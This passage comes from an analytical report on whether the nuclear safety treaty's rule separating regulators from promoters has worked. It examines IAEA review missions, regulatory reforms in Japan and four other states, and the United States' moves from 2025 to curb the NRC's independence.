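The figures on follow-up are better. Between 2018 and 2022, follow-up teams reviewed 669 recommendations and suggestions and closed just under 85 percent of them. Rates for individual countries ranged from 50 to 98 percent. Britain's rate in 2024 was 67 percent. Reviewers may close a finding before the work is complete, so the overall rate probably overstates how much countries had finished by the time of the visit. But it does show that most governments and regulators take the findings seriously enough to start work on them.

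The findings that stayed open often concerned new nuclear laws, national safety policy, or whether the regulator had enough money and staff. A regulator can rewrite its inspection manual itself, but it needs the government or parliament to change a law or raise a budget. This only partly explains why findings stayed open, because others, such as those about management systems, were within the regulator's control. A recommendation to strengthen a regulator's independence would usually require the government to act, so it might well be among the slower ones to close.

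### Invitation, scope and publication

The Euratom directive requires a review every ten years in the European Union, but elsewhere a government can avoid scrutiny by not asking for a mission. A minister who has just forced out the chief regulator has little reason to invite foreign experts to discuss it. The argument for keeping missions voluntary is that an unwelcome team would learn very little, because reviewers depend on the host for documents, interviews and access to plants. Officials who resented the visit could answer every question accurately without giving any useful information.

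A country already reforming its regulator can also invite a mission to get outside support. According to ONR, an earlier mission backed Britain's plan to make its nuclear regulator an independent body and listed legal authority, effective independence, competence and resources as principles to observe. Reviewers returned to independence and funding in 2013, according to ONR's *The IRRS completed its third mission on 9 October 2013*. In June 2014 the government asked for another visit to check its progress. A later IAEA report says no state had previously requested such a check within a year of a mission. The reviewers could not have forced Britain to separate its regulator, but they could make it harder for the government to let the reform lapse partway through.

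The host's influence over the scope is easier to abuse, because the public may hear that a country "passed" a review without learning what the review left out. But a narrower mission can be more thorough. The team that reviewed Britain in 2019 had to sample sixteen authorities in two weeks, so it examined independence in little depth. A small team that spent the whole visit on one regulator and the ministries around it would learn more about independence than a large team that also had to visit hospitals.

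Governments also decide whether and when to publish the reports, which the IAEA encourages but does not require. Publication of the 2019 mission's report depended on ministers' agreement, and ONR's *IRRS Mission draws to a close* (2019) gave February or March 2020 as the expected date. The government published the report with its response on 9 July 2020 (*Nuclear and radiological safety*, 2020). The pandemic may well explain the delay. The 2024 report also took more than eight months to appear, a period that included a general election.

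Some delay in publishing is useful because officials need time to correct errors and decide how to respond to the findings. If the government publishes its response with the report, readers can also hold it to that response. The stronger argument for letting the host country decide whether to publish is that confidentiality encourages candour, which is also the argument for closing the Convention's review meetings. It has the same weakness here when the problem is a minister's interference. The IAEA's *IRRS Worldwide* lists past missions and links to the public reports, so outsiders can at least see when a report is missing.

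### Colleagues with two weeks to look

The reviewers mostly work for regulators that host missions of their own. They may later meet the people they are reviewing at conferences, or find them on the team that visits their own country, which gives them a reason to be polite. But few people outside the profession could tell whether an inspector is asking the right questions at a nuclear plant, and the findings about HSE show that colleagues can be blunt in their criticism.

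The interests that foreign reviewers share with the regulator under review probably affect their judgement on some subjects more than others. They may be too lenient about a weak inspection programme because their own agencies have similar difficulties. They have much less reason to excuse a government that underfunds its regulator or interferes with it, since they would not want their own governments to do the same. If anything, they would probably ask for too much money and autonomy for regulators. Diplomatic caution is a greater danger for a review of independence, because criticising a minister can embarrass the reviewer's own government.

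A more serious problem is that the team has only two weeks. In that time it can find out who appoints the chief regulator and who signs the licences. It can also watch an inspection, although inspectors will be more careful with foreign visitors present. It is very unlikely to be there when a minister telephones about a delayed reactor restart, and the regulator's staff may not mention the call to visitors who will soon leave. The minister may not need to call if the regulator has learned to avoid decisions that annoy the ministry.

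Checking the formal safeguards is still worthwhile. If the law lets a minister overrule the regulator's decisions, reviewers can identify the problem in an afternoon and the government can fix it by changing the law. The self-assessment also gives regulators several months to collect evidence and raise problems they might not volunteer in an interview.

Reviewers could better assess whether a regulator is independent in practice by asking for the complete file on a few expensive decisions, such as whether to order a long shutdown. They could compare the technical staff's advice with the final decision, ask about any contact with ministers in between, and speak separately to people who have left the regulator. This would miss a phone call that nobody recorded, but it would test the safeguards in cases where someone had a reason to get around them. The sections on independence in the 2019 IAEA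 report describe no such exercise.

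## Whether the rule changed regulators in Japan and four other states

Japan accepted the Convention's duty to separate its nuclear regulator from the promoters of nuclear energy, reported to the other parties and hosted an IAEA mission. But until 2012, the year after the Fukushima accident, it kept the regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. South Korea, Brazil, Türkiye and India also took about 15 years or more to separate their regulators in law.

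### A new regulator in the old ministry

Japan first moved some safety work away from nuclear promoters in the 1970s, after a radiation incident aboard the nuclear-powered ship *Mutsu* caused public concern. In 1978 parliament created the Nuclear Safety Commission to advise on safety separately from the Atomic Energy Commission, which planned nuclear policy. But the same government agency provided support for both commissions, according to an annex to the IAEA's 2015 report on Fukushima.

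The Convention entered into force on 24 October 1996, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 91* (2013), and Japan was among its first parties. Five years later, with the treaty already in force, Japan created a new regulator by law, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). The government could have put NISA almost anywhere, but it chose the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) and attached NISA to the ministry's energy agency. Both the ministry and the energy agency promoted nuclear power, so Japan missed a chance to comply with the treaty.

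METI's minister held legal responsibility for regulation and delegated it to NISA. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which was outside the ministry, checked NISA's reviews of licence applications and wrote guides that NISA used as licensing criteria. It could also send the minister recommendations in the Prime Minister's name. The minister had to consider them but did not have to follow them. A third body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, did part of the inspection work.

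This arrangement fails the broad reading of Article 8, because the minister responsible for promoting nuclear power could steer safety decisions. The law required the minister to put safety first whenever it conflicted with promotion, but the same person was still responsible for both.

### The 2007 mission

A team of ten experts from nine countries, led by André-Claude Lacoste, the head of France's nuclear regulator, visited Tokyo from 25 to 30 June 2007. Japan had asked them to review only nuclear power plants and to leave out radiation protection. In the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), they concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" of the energy agency, as the IAEA's standards required. They suggested only that the law could make this clearer in future.

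That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the facts in the same chapter. The standard the reviewers applied required a regulator to be effectively independent of every organisation that promotes nuclear technology. They recorded that METI itself promoted nuclear energy and that NISA's authority came from METI's minister. Yet they compared NISA only with the energy agency, which was also part of METI, and not with METI itself. The chapter describes no decision in which NISA had gone against the wishes of the agency or the ministry.

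The reviewers were more direct about how the Japanese bodies divided their work, writing that their responsibilities seemed "intertwined". They formally recommended clarifying the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, especially in writing safety guides. They also wanted NISA to plan its future staffing and pay more attention to human and organisational causes of accidents. They praised its investigations of past incidents and its programme for managing relations with industry and the public.

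The IAEA's 2007 reviewers asked Japan for clearer roles, but they treated NISA's independence as something that already existed and only needed better wording in the law. Later accounts made this advice sound tougher. In June 2011 an IAEA team investigating Fukushima told the government to preserve regulatory independence and clear roles in all circumstances. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) reported that the IAEA had given Japan the same advice in 2007.

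Japan was slow to act even on the milder advice. The Atomic Energy Society of Japan, a professional body, noted that the government had not applied for a follow-up mission. It contrasted this with Sweden, where the chief regulator invited outsiders to examine the agency's ability to conduct reviews in response to an incident at the Barsebäck plant, then followed their advice. According to the Associated Press report *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016), Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted a later IAEA team, said the 2007 mission had also criticised Japan's inspections and that Japan never took action.

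### Four review meetings

The other parties to the Convention had four chances to discuss Japan's regulator before the accident, at the review meetings from 1999 to 2008. According to GAO, the public summary of the 2008 meeting mentioned continuing concerns about the independence of some parties' regulators.

The summaries did not discuss Japan's case. Montjoie, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2015 bulletin, considers that Japan was breaking the Convention in at least two ways, by failing to make its regulator independent and by preparing poorly for emergencies. He complains that the summaries made no specific comment on such breaches by Japan or other states. The meetings' discussions are confidential, so another state may have raised Japan's case there, but if one did, it had no visible effect.

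The way the parties grouped themselves may not have helped. There were six Country Groups at the time, and the rules put each of the six countries with the most reactors in a different group. GAO lists these countries as the United States, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom. This spread expertise evenly, but it also meant that Japan's group never included the other five countries' regulators, who had the most experience with reactor fleets as large as Japan's.

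The Government of Japan finished its *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting* in September 2010, six months before the accident. When the parties met on 4 April 2011 to discuss the new round of reports, the cores of three Japanese reactors had already melted.

### What the investigators found after Fukushima

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant's outside power supply. About 40 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site and disabled most of the emergency generators. The tsunami was roughly ten metres higher than the plant's design allowed for. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

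Parliament appointed an independent commission of ten people, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a medical doctor and former president of the Science Council of Japan. The commission interviewed 1,167 people and held 19 public meetings. Its report, published on 5 July 2012, blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and the Tokyo Electric Power Company, which ran the plant. It called the regulators' independence from politicians, promoting ministries and operators "a mockery", in a passage quoted by Kimberly Sexton, a lawyer at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency.

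Kurokawa's commission had far better evidence than the 2007 reviewers, who spent six days in the country as NISA's guests. The commission also found that the regulators lacked expertise and commitment and ignored international safety standards, so its findings don't show that moving NISA to another ministry would have prevented the accident. A separate NISA with the same staff would still have had to challenge a large company that probably knew more about its plants. The commission warned that replacing people or renaming institutions would not be enough.

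*The Safety Culture of the Regulator* (McBride, 2021) lists the main findings about Japanese regulation from the IAEA's own 2015 report on the accident. Several organisations shared the work of regulation, and it was not fully clear which could issue binding instructions on a safety problem without delay. The inspection programme was so rigid that inspectors had trouble checking plants at the right times or noticing new problems. Japan's rules also fell short of international practice in some important areas, including how often companies had to reconsider hazards such as floods.

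McBride's list does not include NISA's position inside METI. Montjoie, too, thought the IAEA's reports after the accident mentioned Japan's breaches only implicitly or "delicately". The IAEA has an obvious reason to write this way because it depends on its members' cooperation, but this makes its reports less useful for judging whether a country complied.

In 2007, almost four years before the accident, the IAEA's reviewers identified two real weaknesses, unclear roles and weak inspections, which appeared again in the 2015 findings. The government left both in place. The reviewers did not give the government strong advice on independence.

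### The authority that replaced NISA

In August 2011, five months after the accident, the cabinet decided to replace NISA. It planned a new agency that would be attached to the environment ministry, have one person in charge, and also take over the Nuclear Safety Commission's work. The government hoped to have the agency running by April 2012 but sent the bill to parliament only at the end of January.

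On 20 April 2012 the opposition parties proposed a different design, a commission with several members, and after negotiations both sides submitted a joint bill on 15 June. The law was in place by 27 June, about a week before Kurokawa's commission published its report. The report therefore can't have caused the reform, although the commission's televised hearings may have added to the pressure on politicians.

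The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) opened on 19 September 2012. The Prime Minister appoints its chair and four other commissioners to five-year terms, with the consent of both houses of parliament. Commissioners serve until their successors take office, so a government cannot weaken the authority by leaving seats empty. Sexton points out that American nuclear commissioners do not have this protection.

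The NRA is administratively part of the environment ministry, but its legal status frees it from control or supervision by the rest of the government, including ministers. The law also requires each commissioner to act independently and to have relevant knowledge and experience. These provisions satisfy both readings of Article 8. Negotiations in parliament seem to have made the regulator stronger than the cabinet had intended, because a minister could more easily pressure one agency head than five commissioners with staggered or overlapping support in parliament.

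### What later missions found

The IAEA returned from 10 to 22 January 2016 with a much wider remit. The mission covered research reactors, waste, fuel plants and radiation sources as well as power plants, according to the title pages of the IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016). The IAEA (2016) announced that the team said the NRA had demonstrated independence and transparency but needed more technical competence as Japan prepared to restart reactors. The team also wanted better inspections, an issue the earlier mission had raised nine years before. The NRA's chair, Shunichi Tanaka, agreed that inspections and staffing were the main challenges.

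Unlike its predecessor, the NRA had a follow-up mission, which ran from 14 to 21 January 2020 (IAEA, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to Japan*, 2020). The remaining advice was mostly about running the organisation and protecting people. According to the IAEA, the reviewers told the NRA to fully implement its new management system and oversee workers' radiation protection more closely, and they asked for regular emergency exercises for the transport of radioactive material.

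The IAEA sent another mission to Japan from 26 January to 6 February 2026 and sent its report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). In March, before the report was sent, Japan's ambassador said the IAEA had observed "a highly independent regulator" (Kaifu, 2026, *Statement by Ambassador KAIFU Atsushi at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*).

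Praise from IAEA missions deserves some caution in Japan's case, because the same programme had approved of NISA's independence. But Japan has since changed the regulator's position in government. In 2007 the reviewers had to explain how a regulator could be independent when its powers belonged to a minister who also promoted nuclear power. The NRA has no such minister above it. It has also made at least one decision that a dependent regulator would have found very difficult. In November 2024 it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart, because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it. This was the NRA's first such refusal.

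### South Korea

South Korea separated its regulator a year before Japan did, although the accident happened in Japan. The Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety, which did the technical regulatory work, had answered to the ministry of education, science and technology, which was also responsible for promoting nuclear energy. South Korea was also one of the Convention's first parties, so the duty of separation had applied to it since October 1996.

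The National Assembly had begun to reform the system before the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and the accident sped up the reform. The assembly passed the law on 29 June 2011. The Nuclear Safety and Security Commission opened on 26 October, and the institute became one of its two technical support organisations.

The new commission had nine members, only two of them full-time, serving three-year terms that the government could renew once. The law forbids interference in the commission's work and does not allow members who have worked for nuclear companies or taken part in those companies' research projects. This protects the commission from industry better than many countries' laws do, but it also reduces the number of available experts.

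The commission's position in government was less satisfactory. It first reported directly to the President and later to the Prime Minister. Reporting to a head of government is better than reporting to a ministry that promotes nuclear power only if the head of government isn't promoting it too. GAO noted in 2010 that a group of South Korean companies had recently won a $20 billion contract to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates. A South Korean president therefore had good reasons to care about the industry's success. Short terms that the government can renew also give it some influence over members who want to stay.

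### Brazil, Türkiye and India

Brazil's National Nuclear Energy Commission was much like the old American AEC. It licensed and inspected nuclear plants, but it also ran research reactors, produced radioactive materials for medicine and promoted nuclear technology. Brazil joined the Convention in 1997, and in October 2021 it passed a law creating a separate National Nuclear Safety Authority. The authority could not start work until it had directors, which apparently took until 2025, and the old commission kept regulating in the meantime. No Brazilian reactor accident preceded the reform. The government more likely acted because it wanted to expand the nuclear industry, which made it more awkward for one body to hold both roles.

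Türkiye also gave both jobs to one body, the Turkish Atomic Energy Authority. For most of the period this mattered less than it did in Brazil, because Türkiye had no nuclear power plant to regulate. That changed when the Russian state company Rosatom began building one at Akkuyu, on the Mediterranean coast. The government created a separate Nuclear Regulatory Authority by decree in July 2018, a few months after construction started and while it was reorganising the state around a stronger presidency. The Constitutional Court later annulled the decree, and parliament gave the authority a new legal basis in 2022.

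India's government created the Atomic Energy Regulatory Board in 1983 by an order that a later government could have withdrawn without asking parliament. The board answered to the Atomic Energy Commission, whose chair also headed the department that developed and ran the country's reactors. India joined the Convention in 2005. After Fukushima, the government introduced a bill to create a regulator established by law, but it lapsed in 2014 without passing. In 2015, an IAEA mission advised India to write the regulator's independence into law.

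India finally gave the board a statutory basis in December 2025, in a law whose main purpose was to open nuclear power to private companies. The government can no longer abolish the board by order, but the board's independence from the atomic energy department also depends on who chooses its members and controls its budget. The law may therefore be only a step towards separating the two.

### How long separation took

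All five states were parties to the Convention in early 2013, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2013 bulletin. By then only Japan and South Korea had separated their regulators.

| State | Bound since | Arrangement before reform | Legal separation | Delay in years | Events near the reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | October 1996 | Regulator under a promoting ministry | October 2011 | 15.0 | Reform already under way, then Fukushima |
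| Japan | October 1996 | Regulator inside a promoting ministry | September 2012 | 15.9 | Fukushima |
| India | 2005 | Board answering to the promoters, with no statute of its own | December 2025 (statutory footing) | About 20 | Opening to private companies |
| Türkiye | 1996 | One agency with both jobs | 2018 | About 22 | First power plant and a new presidential system |
| Brazil | 1997 | One agency with both jobs | 2021 (at work from about 2025) | About 24 (about 28 to a working authority) | Plans to expand the industry |

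The dates for Brazil, Türkiye and India are approximate, and anyone who needs exact intervals should check them against the legislation. The delays are also not quite comparable. Japan's delay was much more dangerous to the public than Türkiye's, because Japan had one of the world's largest reactor fleets throughout its almost 16 years, while Türkiye had no nuclear power plant for most of its 22.

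### Why the reforms happened when they did

The treaty cannot explain when any of the five states acted, because its duty of separation stayed the same throughout. Something else must have changed shortly before each government acted. In Japan this was clearly the accident. The government had defended its arrangement for years, but within five months of the accident it decided to abolish it.

But an accident does not determine what kind of regulator a country ends up with. Sexton recounts that after Three Mile Island, two American inquiries recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. One of them, which the NRC itself had commissioned, also proposed that the agency's standards take effect only after the President and Congress approved them. President Carter instead kept the commission and gave its chair more power. Both inquiries concluded that the NRC was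 badly led, and were willing to give up some of its independence to fix this.

Japan's investigators and politicians, by contrast, favored separating nuclear regulation from promotion, and the international rules probably helped. Japan had already accepted a duty to separate the two, and the IAEA's team repeated the point in Tokyo about two months before the cabinet's decision. Sexton judges that the final law reflected the principles in the nuclear safety treaties. Japanese politicians could easily have reached the same conclusion without any treaty, since everyone could see that METI did both jobs. Still, a ready-made solution that the government has already accepted is useful in a crisis, particularly to those who want the stronger reform.

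The Soviet Union had no agreed international model to follow in 1986. Its nuclear safety regulator was three years old when Chernobyl exploded, and belonged to the same state authorities that built the plants and generated the electricity. The country had no nuclear energy law. Russia adopted one, with an explicit rule on the regulator's independence, in November 1995, more than nine years after the accident and more than a year after the Convention's adoption. Japan passed its law about 15 months after the Fukushima accident. The collapse of the Soviet state explains much of the difference, so the comparison only weakly supports the idea that an agreed international model speeds up reform.

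South Korea's assembly had started work on its law before Fukushima, so the accident cannot be the original cause, but it very likely explains why the law passed so quickly. In India, the accident did not lead to reform. The government responded with a bill, but parliament let it lapse. India had not had a meltdown itself, its nuclear establishment was powerful, and attention moved on. The law that passed 11 years later was part of a plan to bring in private money.

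Foreign suppliers may have wanted these reforms too. A company building a reactor abroad has reason to prefer a competent regulator, because an accident would damage its business everywhere. Russian officials told GAO around 2010 that Russia might make further help with Iran's Bushehr reactor conditional on Iran joining the Convention. Russia finished the reactor and Iran has still not joined, so Russia either never imposed the condition or dropped it. Türkiye created its new regulator around the time Russian construction began there, but this is weak evidence that Russia demanded the change, because a government about to have its first nuclear plant needs a real regulator whatever the supplier thinks.

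Domestic politics mattered in every case, usually because it determined when a reform could pass and what form it took. Japan's opposition parties got a commission instead of a single agency head. Türkiye's government was already restructuring the state by decree. In Brazil and India, the reforms came with plans for more nuclear power. Promoters of nuclear power can have a commercial interest in separating regulation from promotion once they need outsiders' money and trust, even though they are supposed to gain from a weak regulator. New investors want to know that licences will survive a change of government or a court challenge, and existing state companies may not want a regulator that also works for their competitors' owner.

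The evidence suggests that the accident explains most of the timing of reform in Japan and part of it in South Korea. Plans for the nuclear industry are the best explanation in the other three states, though there is less evidence for that. The treaty and the reviews seem to have mattered mainly by giving reformers a standard to cite once a government was ready to act, and they rarely made a reluctant government willing to do so.

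### The states that are missing

These five cases are a biased sample because separation came late in all of them. Almost any treaty would look ineffective if it were judged only by such cases. They do show that a state could belong to the Convention for 15 years or more without separating its regulator in law, and that neither the review meetings nor the missions reliably prevented this. Estimating how often this happened, or how many governments acted sooner because of the treaty, would require evidence from other states.

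Representatives of China and Pakistan told GAO in 2010 that the treaty had helped make their regulators more independent. An Austrian regulator said that promoting capable regulators was one of the treaty's greatest contributions, and American officials said that many parties had strengthened their regulators.

The Chinese and Pakistani statements are useful because they describe change without a major accident at home. But they include no dates, no named reforms and no account of what would have happened without the treaty. A regulator can also become more independent and still be far from independent. If it goes from very weak to fairly weak, its government can truthfully give the treaty some credit.

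No study has compared all the parties to the Convention in a way that would fairly test the rule's effect. Researchers would need to record how each state's regulator related to the promoters when the state joined and in each later year, then see whether changes became more common after joining, after a critical review or after an accident elsewhere. They would also need to count the states that reformed in order to join, since the treaty would have affected them before they became members.

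India allows only a very limited before-and-after comparison, which is possible because its nuclear regulatory board existed long before the country joined the Convention. The board worked without a statute of its own for about 22 years before India joined and for about 20 years afterwards.

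## How the rule fared as the United States changed its regulator from 2025

Japan, South Korea, Brazil, Türkiye and India all moved towards separating their regulators, however slowly. The United States had separated its own in 1974, two decades before the Convention. Since 2025 it has given the president and the Department of Energy more influence over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The American case therefore tests whether Article 8 helps a country keep a separation it already has.

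### The protections before 2025

The president nominates the NRC's five commissioners and the Senate confirms them. They serve staggered five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Under the 1974 Act, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so a president who disliked a commissioner's decision had to wait for that commissioner's term to end. According to Stein, only the commissioners can issue a reactor licence, and they must issue one if the reactor meets the requirements.

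The commissioners also made the final decision on the agency's rules. Most federal agencies must wait for the White House to review significant draft rules before finalizing them, but the NRC was exempt. Presidents, not Congress, had granted the exemption, so a later president could withdraw it.

Inside the agency, career staff assess each application, and the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards gives a separate opinion in public. The committee is the panel that had doubts about the Lake Erie reactor in 1956.

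### Two executive orders

President Trump withdrew the exemption on 18 February 2025 with Executive Order 14215, which covers all independent regulatory agencies. The order also required their chairs to consult the White House regularly and coordinate policies and priorities with it.

According to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026), a draft rule becomes public only once the NRC and the White House reviewers agree on it, and the NRC said the president decides if they can't. The reviewers have looked at routine matters such as the annual licence fees, and they have been slow. The commissioners were ready to publish a draft rule on fusion energy in May 2025, but it went to the White House in July and was still there the following February.

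*The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (Bowen and Ponangi, 2026) summarises a private meeting in February 2026 at which former commissioners and senior staff discussed the review. It does not name the speakers. One argued that the law gives each commissioner one vote, so the chair could not agree a change with the White House and impose it on the majority. But the speaker was unsure what would happen in such a dispute, and thought the public would never find out. Commissioners have traditionally explained their votes in writing, but another speaker expected that in future the public would see only the proposed and final rules, and that the votes might stay confidential for 20 years or more.

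Executive Order 14300, of 23 May 2025, dealt with the NRC alone. It was one of a set of orders meant to add 300 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, according to *Maintaining the Credibility and Independence of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), an article in The National Interest. The order told the NRC to:

- review all its regulations within 18 months;
- decide on new reactors within fixed periods, 18 months at most;
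- reconsider its radiation standards;
- create a faster route for designs that the Energy or Defense Department had already tested and approved.

Some of this was not new. According to the article, bipartisan laws passed in 2019 and 2024 had already directed the NRC to license reactors faster and adapt to new technology.

The order also brought promoters of nuclear power into the agency's work. Camacho reported that Energy Department officials joined a board overseeing the reforms. The order gave the NRC a representative of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office. Adam Blake took the post. Five federal officials told Camacho that one of Blake's main tasks was to carry out the Energy Secretary's vision for nuclear policy. Two Energy Department officials said Blake had not told commissioners how to vote on any specific item.

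The best-known dispute concerns a meeting in June 2025. David Wright, then the NRC's chair, told the Senate that Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, had said the NRC would "sort of rubber-stamp" reactors that the two departments approved. Wright testified that he replied, "We don't rubber-stamp anything at the NRC" (E&E News' *Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing*). Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho that Cohen had only proposed that the agencies review designs at the same time. NRC guidance from January 2026 fits that milder account, since it lets NRC staff observe the other departments' reviews and ask questions, but the NRC still issues commercial licences.

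A second remark is harder to explain away. At a meeting in Idaho, Cohen said, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do," according to records that ProPublica reviewed. The remark shows what an influential official in the department that promotes nuclear power expected, but not whether the commissioners obeyed.

### The removal of a commissioner

On 13 June 2025, the White House emailed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic NRC commissioner whose term ran until 2029, to say that his position was terminated. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before.

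Hanson called the removal illegal because the president had given no cause. A White House spokesperson replied that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (Siegel and Tamborrino, 2025, *President Trump Fires Democrat Nuclear Safety Commissioner*). That is a reason to want a different commissioner, but it does not amount to inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

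Some supporters of nuclear power objected too. The American Nuclear Society, a professional body, said that arbitrarily removing commissioners created uncertainty that could delay new plants, according to Utility Dive.

Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner who had long wanted the NRC to relax some of its standards, resigned that summer. She cited family reasons, but people with first-hand knowledge gave Camacho a different account, in which a White House official had made clear to Caputo that the Energy Secretary was in charge. If that account is right, it matters more than the removal for judging compliance with Article 8, but it depends on unnamed sources.

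### The Supreme Court's ruling

The legal dispute over such removals reached the Supreme Court through another agency. In March 2025 the president fired Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, because her service did not fit the administration's priorities. By statute, the president could remove FTC commissioners only on the same three grounds that applied to NRC commissioners. The court had upheld that limit in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor*.

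On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overturned the 1935 decision. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, who cannot be responsible for officials he or she cannot remove. The FTC uses executive power because it makes binding rules, investigates companies and enforces the law against them, so its members must answer to the president.

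The ruling decided only the FTC's case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes similar removal protections at other agencies as on "precarious legal footing". The NRC makes binding rules, inspects companies and penalises them. Scott Segal, an energy lawyer at Bracewell (2026), said these were precisely the functions that the majority assigned to the president.

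The court treated the Federal Reserve, the central bank, as a possible exception because it resembles the early national banks. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) argues that the NRC, created in 1974, has no such history. A president can therefore very likely now dismiss an NRC commissioner for any reason, although no court has yet ruled on the NRC.

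The other protections remain in the statute, including the limit of three commissioners from one party and the requirement for a majority vote. The NRC must still find reasonable assurance of adequate protection for public health and safety, and opponents of a licence can still challenge it in court. But these protections are weaker when the president can remove commissioners. If a majority refused to adopt a rule that the White House had rewritten, the president could fire them immediately.

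### Rewriting the rules

The NRC spent much of 2026 rewriting its rules. In September, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, the senior Democrats on the House and Senate subcommittees that fund the agency, wrote to its chair, Ho Nieh. They counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents in the work under Executive Order 14300 (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The first two figures probably overlap, since a single rulemaking can change several regulations.

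The main steps appear in the letter, in headlines from the American Nuclear Society and in NRC announcements carried by Newsroom America.

| Date announced or reported in 2026 | Change | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | A new licensing route for advanced reactors, known as Part 53 | Final |
| 30 March | A leaner inspection programme for operating reactors | Adopted |
| 15 July | Removal of the rule that radiation doses be "as low as reasonably achievable" | Proposed |
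| 11 September | A broad overhaul of the rules on reactor licensing and oversight | Proposed |
| 22 October | Use of test data from Energy Department and military reactor projects in licence applications | Final |
| 12 November | A narrower role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards | Direct final rule |

The order's 18-month deadline fell around 23 November, ten weeks after the NRC proposed its broad overhaul. To finish on time, the NRC would have had to take public comments, revise the text and clear it with the White House in that time.

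Regulators are supposed to drop requirements that don't help, so whether a rule change shows lost independence depends on who decided it and why. That is hard to establish for the radiation proposal. In January 2026 the Energy Department dropped the same principle for its own sites. According to Camacho, a memo signed by the Energy Secretary said this would advance the department's discussions with the NRC about relaxing radiation standards. Six months later the NRC proposed to drop the principle too. The NRC may have followed the Energy Department, both may have followed the president's order, or the NRC's staff may have been persuaded by the science.

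Kaptur and Murray asked for the documents that could settle such questions: commissioners' votes, formal dissents by staff, the advisory committee's letters and the technical basis for each change. As members of the minority, they could do little to force their release. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and will run the committees that oversee the NRC from January, according to August (2026) in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump*.

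The agency has been doing this work with fewer people. ProPublica counted 443 departures and 57 arrivals between January 2025 and February 2026. Staff also proposed an inspection programme that could cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). Shorter inspections may be justified at plants with good records, but they are also convenient for an agency that has lost inspectors.

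### What the other parties heard

The United States finished its National Report in August 2025, six months after the first order and two months after Hanson's removal. The NRC wrote in Section 8.2 that legislation ensures its "effective independence" and keeps its functions separate from those of promoters of nuclear energy. As evidence, it cited the rule that a president may remove commissioners only for cause. The section does not mention Executive Order 14300 or the president's removal of Hanson without a stated cause.

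It is more open about Executive Order 14215, telling other states that the president had ended the NRC's exemption from White House review and that the NRC was "currently evaluating" the order. According to Camacho's dates, the draft fusion rule was already at the White House by then. The NRC may have meant that it was still working out the order's legal limits, but a foreign reader could easily have concluded that White House review had not started.

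The section's statements about legislation accurately described the statute. But in August 2025 the section already gave an incomplete account of how the agency was working, and it was badly out of date when the NRC published it unchanged in May 2026.

Other states had until 15 December 2025 to send written questions, and Hanson's removal was public knowledge by then. It is not publicly known whether any of them asked about it. The Convention on Nuclear Safety summary of the April 2026 meeting does not single out the United States on this subject. *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), an account by the French regulator ASNR, says that ASNR sent questions to more than 80 countries and that its president met the NRC separately, but does not say what they discussed. It reports that much of the debate over the summary concerned Ukraine.

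The NRC may still publish the questions and its answers. Its *United States of America National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* page lists those for the March 2023 meeting with a date of February 2024, eleven months later. The United States could also release the report that its Country Group agreed on, as Sweden's regulator has done with the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Country Review Report for Sweden* (2026).

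The timing was unlucky in any case, because the Supreme Court ruled two months after the meeting closed. The parties' next regular meeting is in April 2029, three months after President Trump's term ends.

### What Article 8(2) covers

The clearest issue under Article 8(2) is the NRC's separation from the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power. Greenwald (2026), who heads the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a group that supports new reactors, distinguishes this separation from the politics of appointments and notes that the Convention reflects the separation. The United States still complies with the narrow reading of the article, because the NRC and the department are different bodies with different legal functions. The broad reading also requires that the department be unable to steer safety decisions. The presence of department officials on the reform board is hard to reconcile with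 that requirement, and an Energy Secretary who actually controlled the commissioners would plainly breach it.

The evidence is too weak to establish that this has happened, but it justifies a pointed question from another state, such as what the Energy Department's officials may see, propose or block at the NRC.

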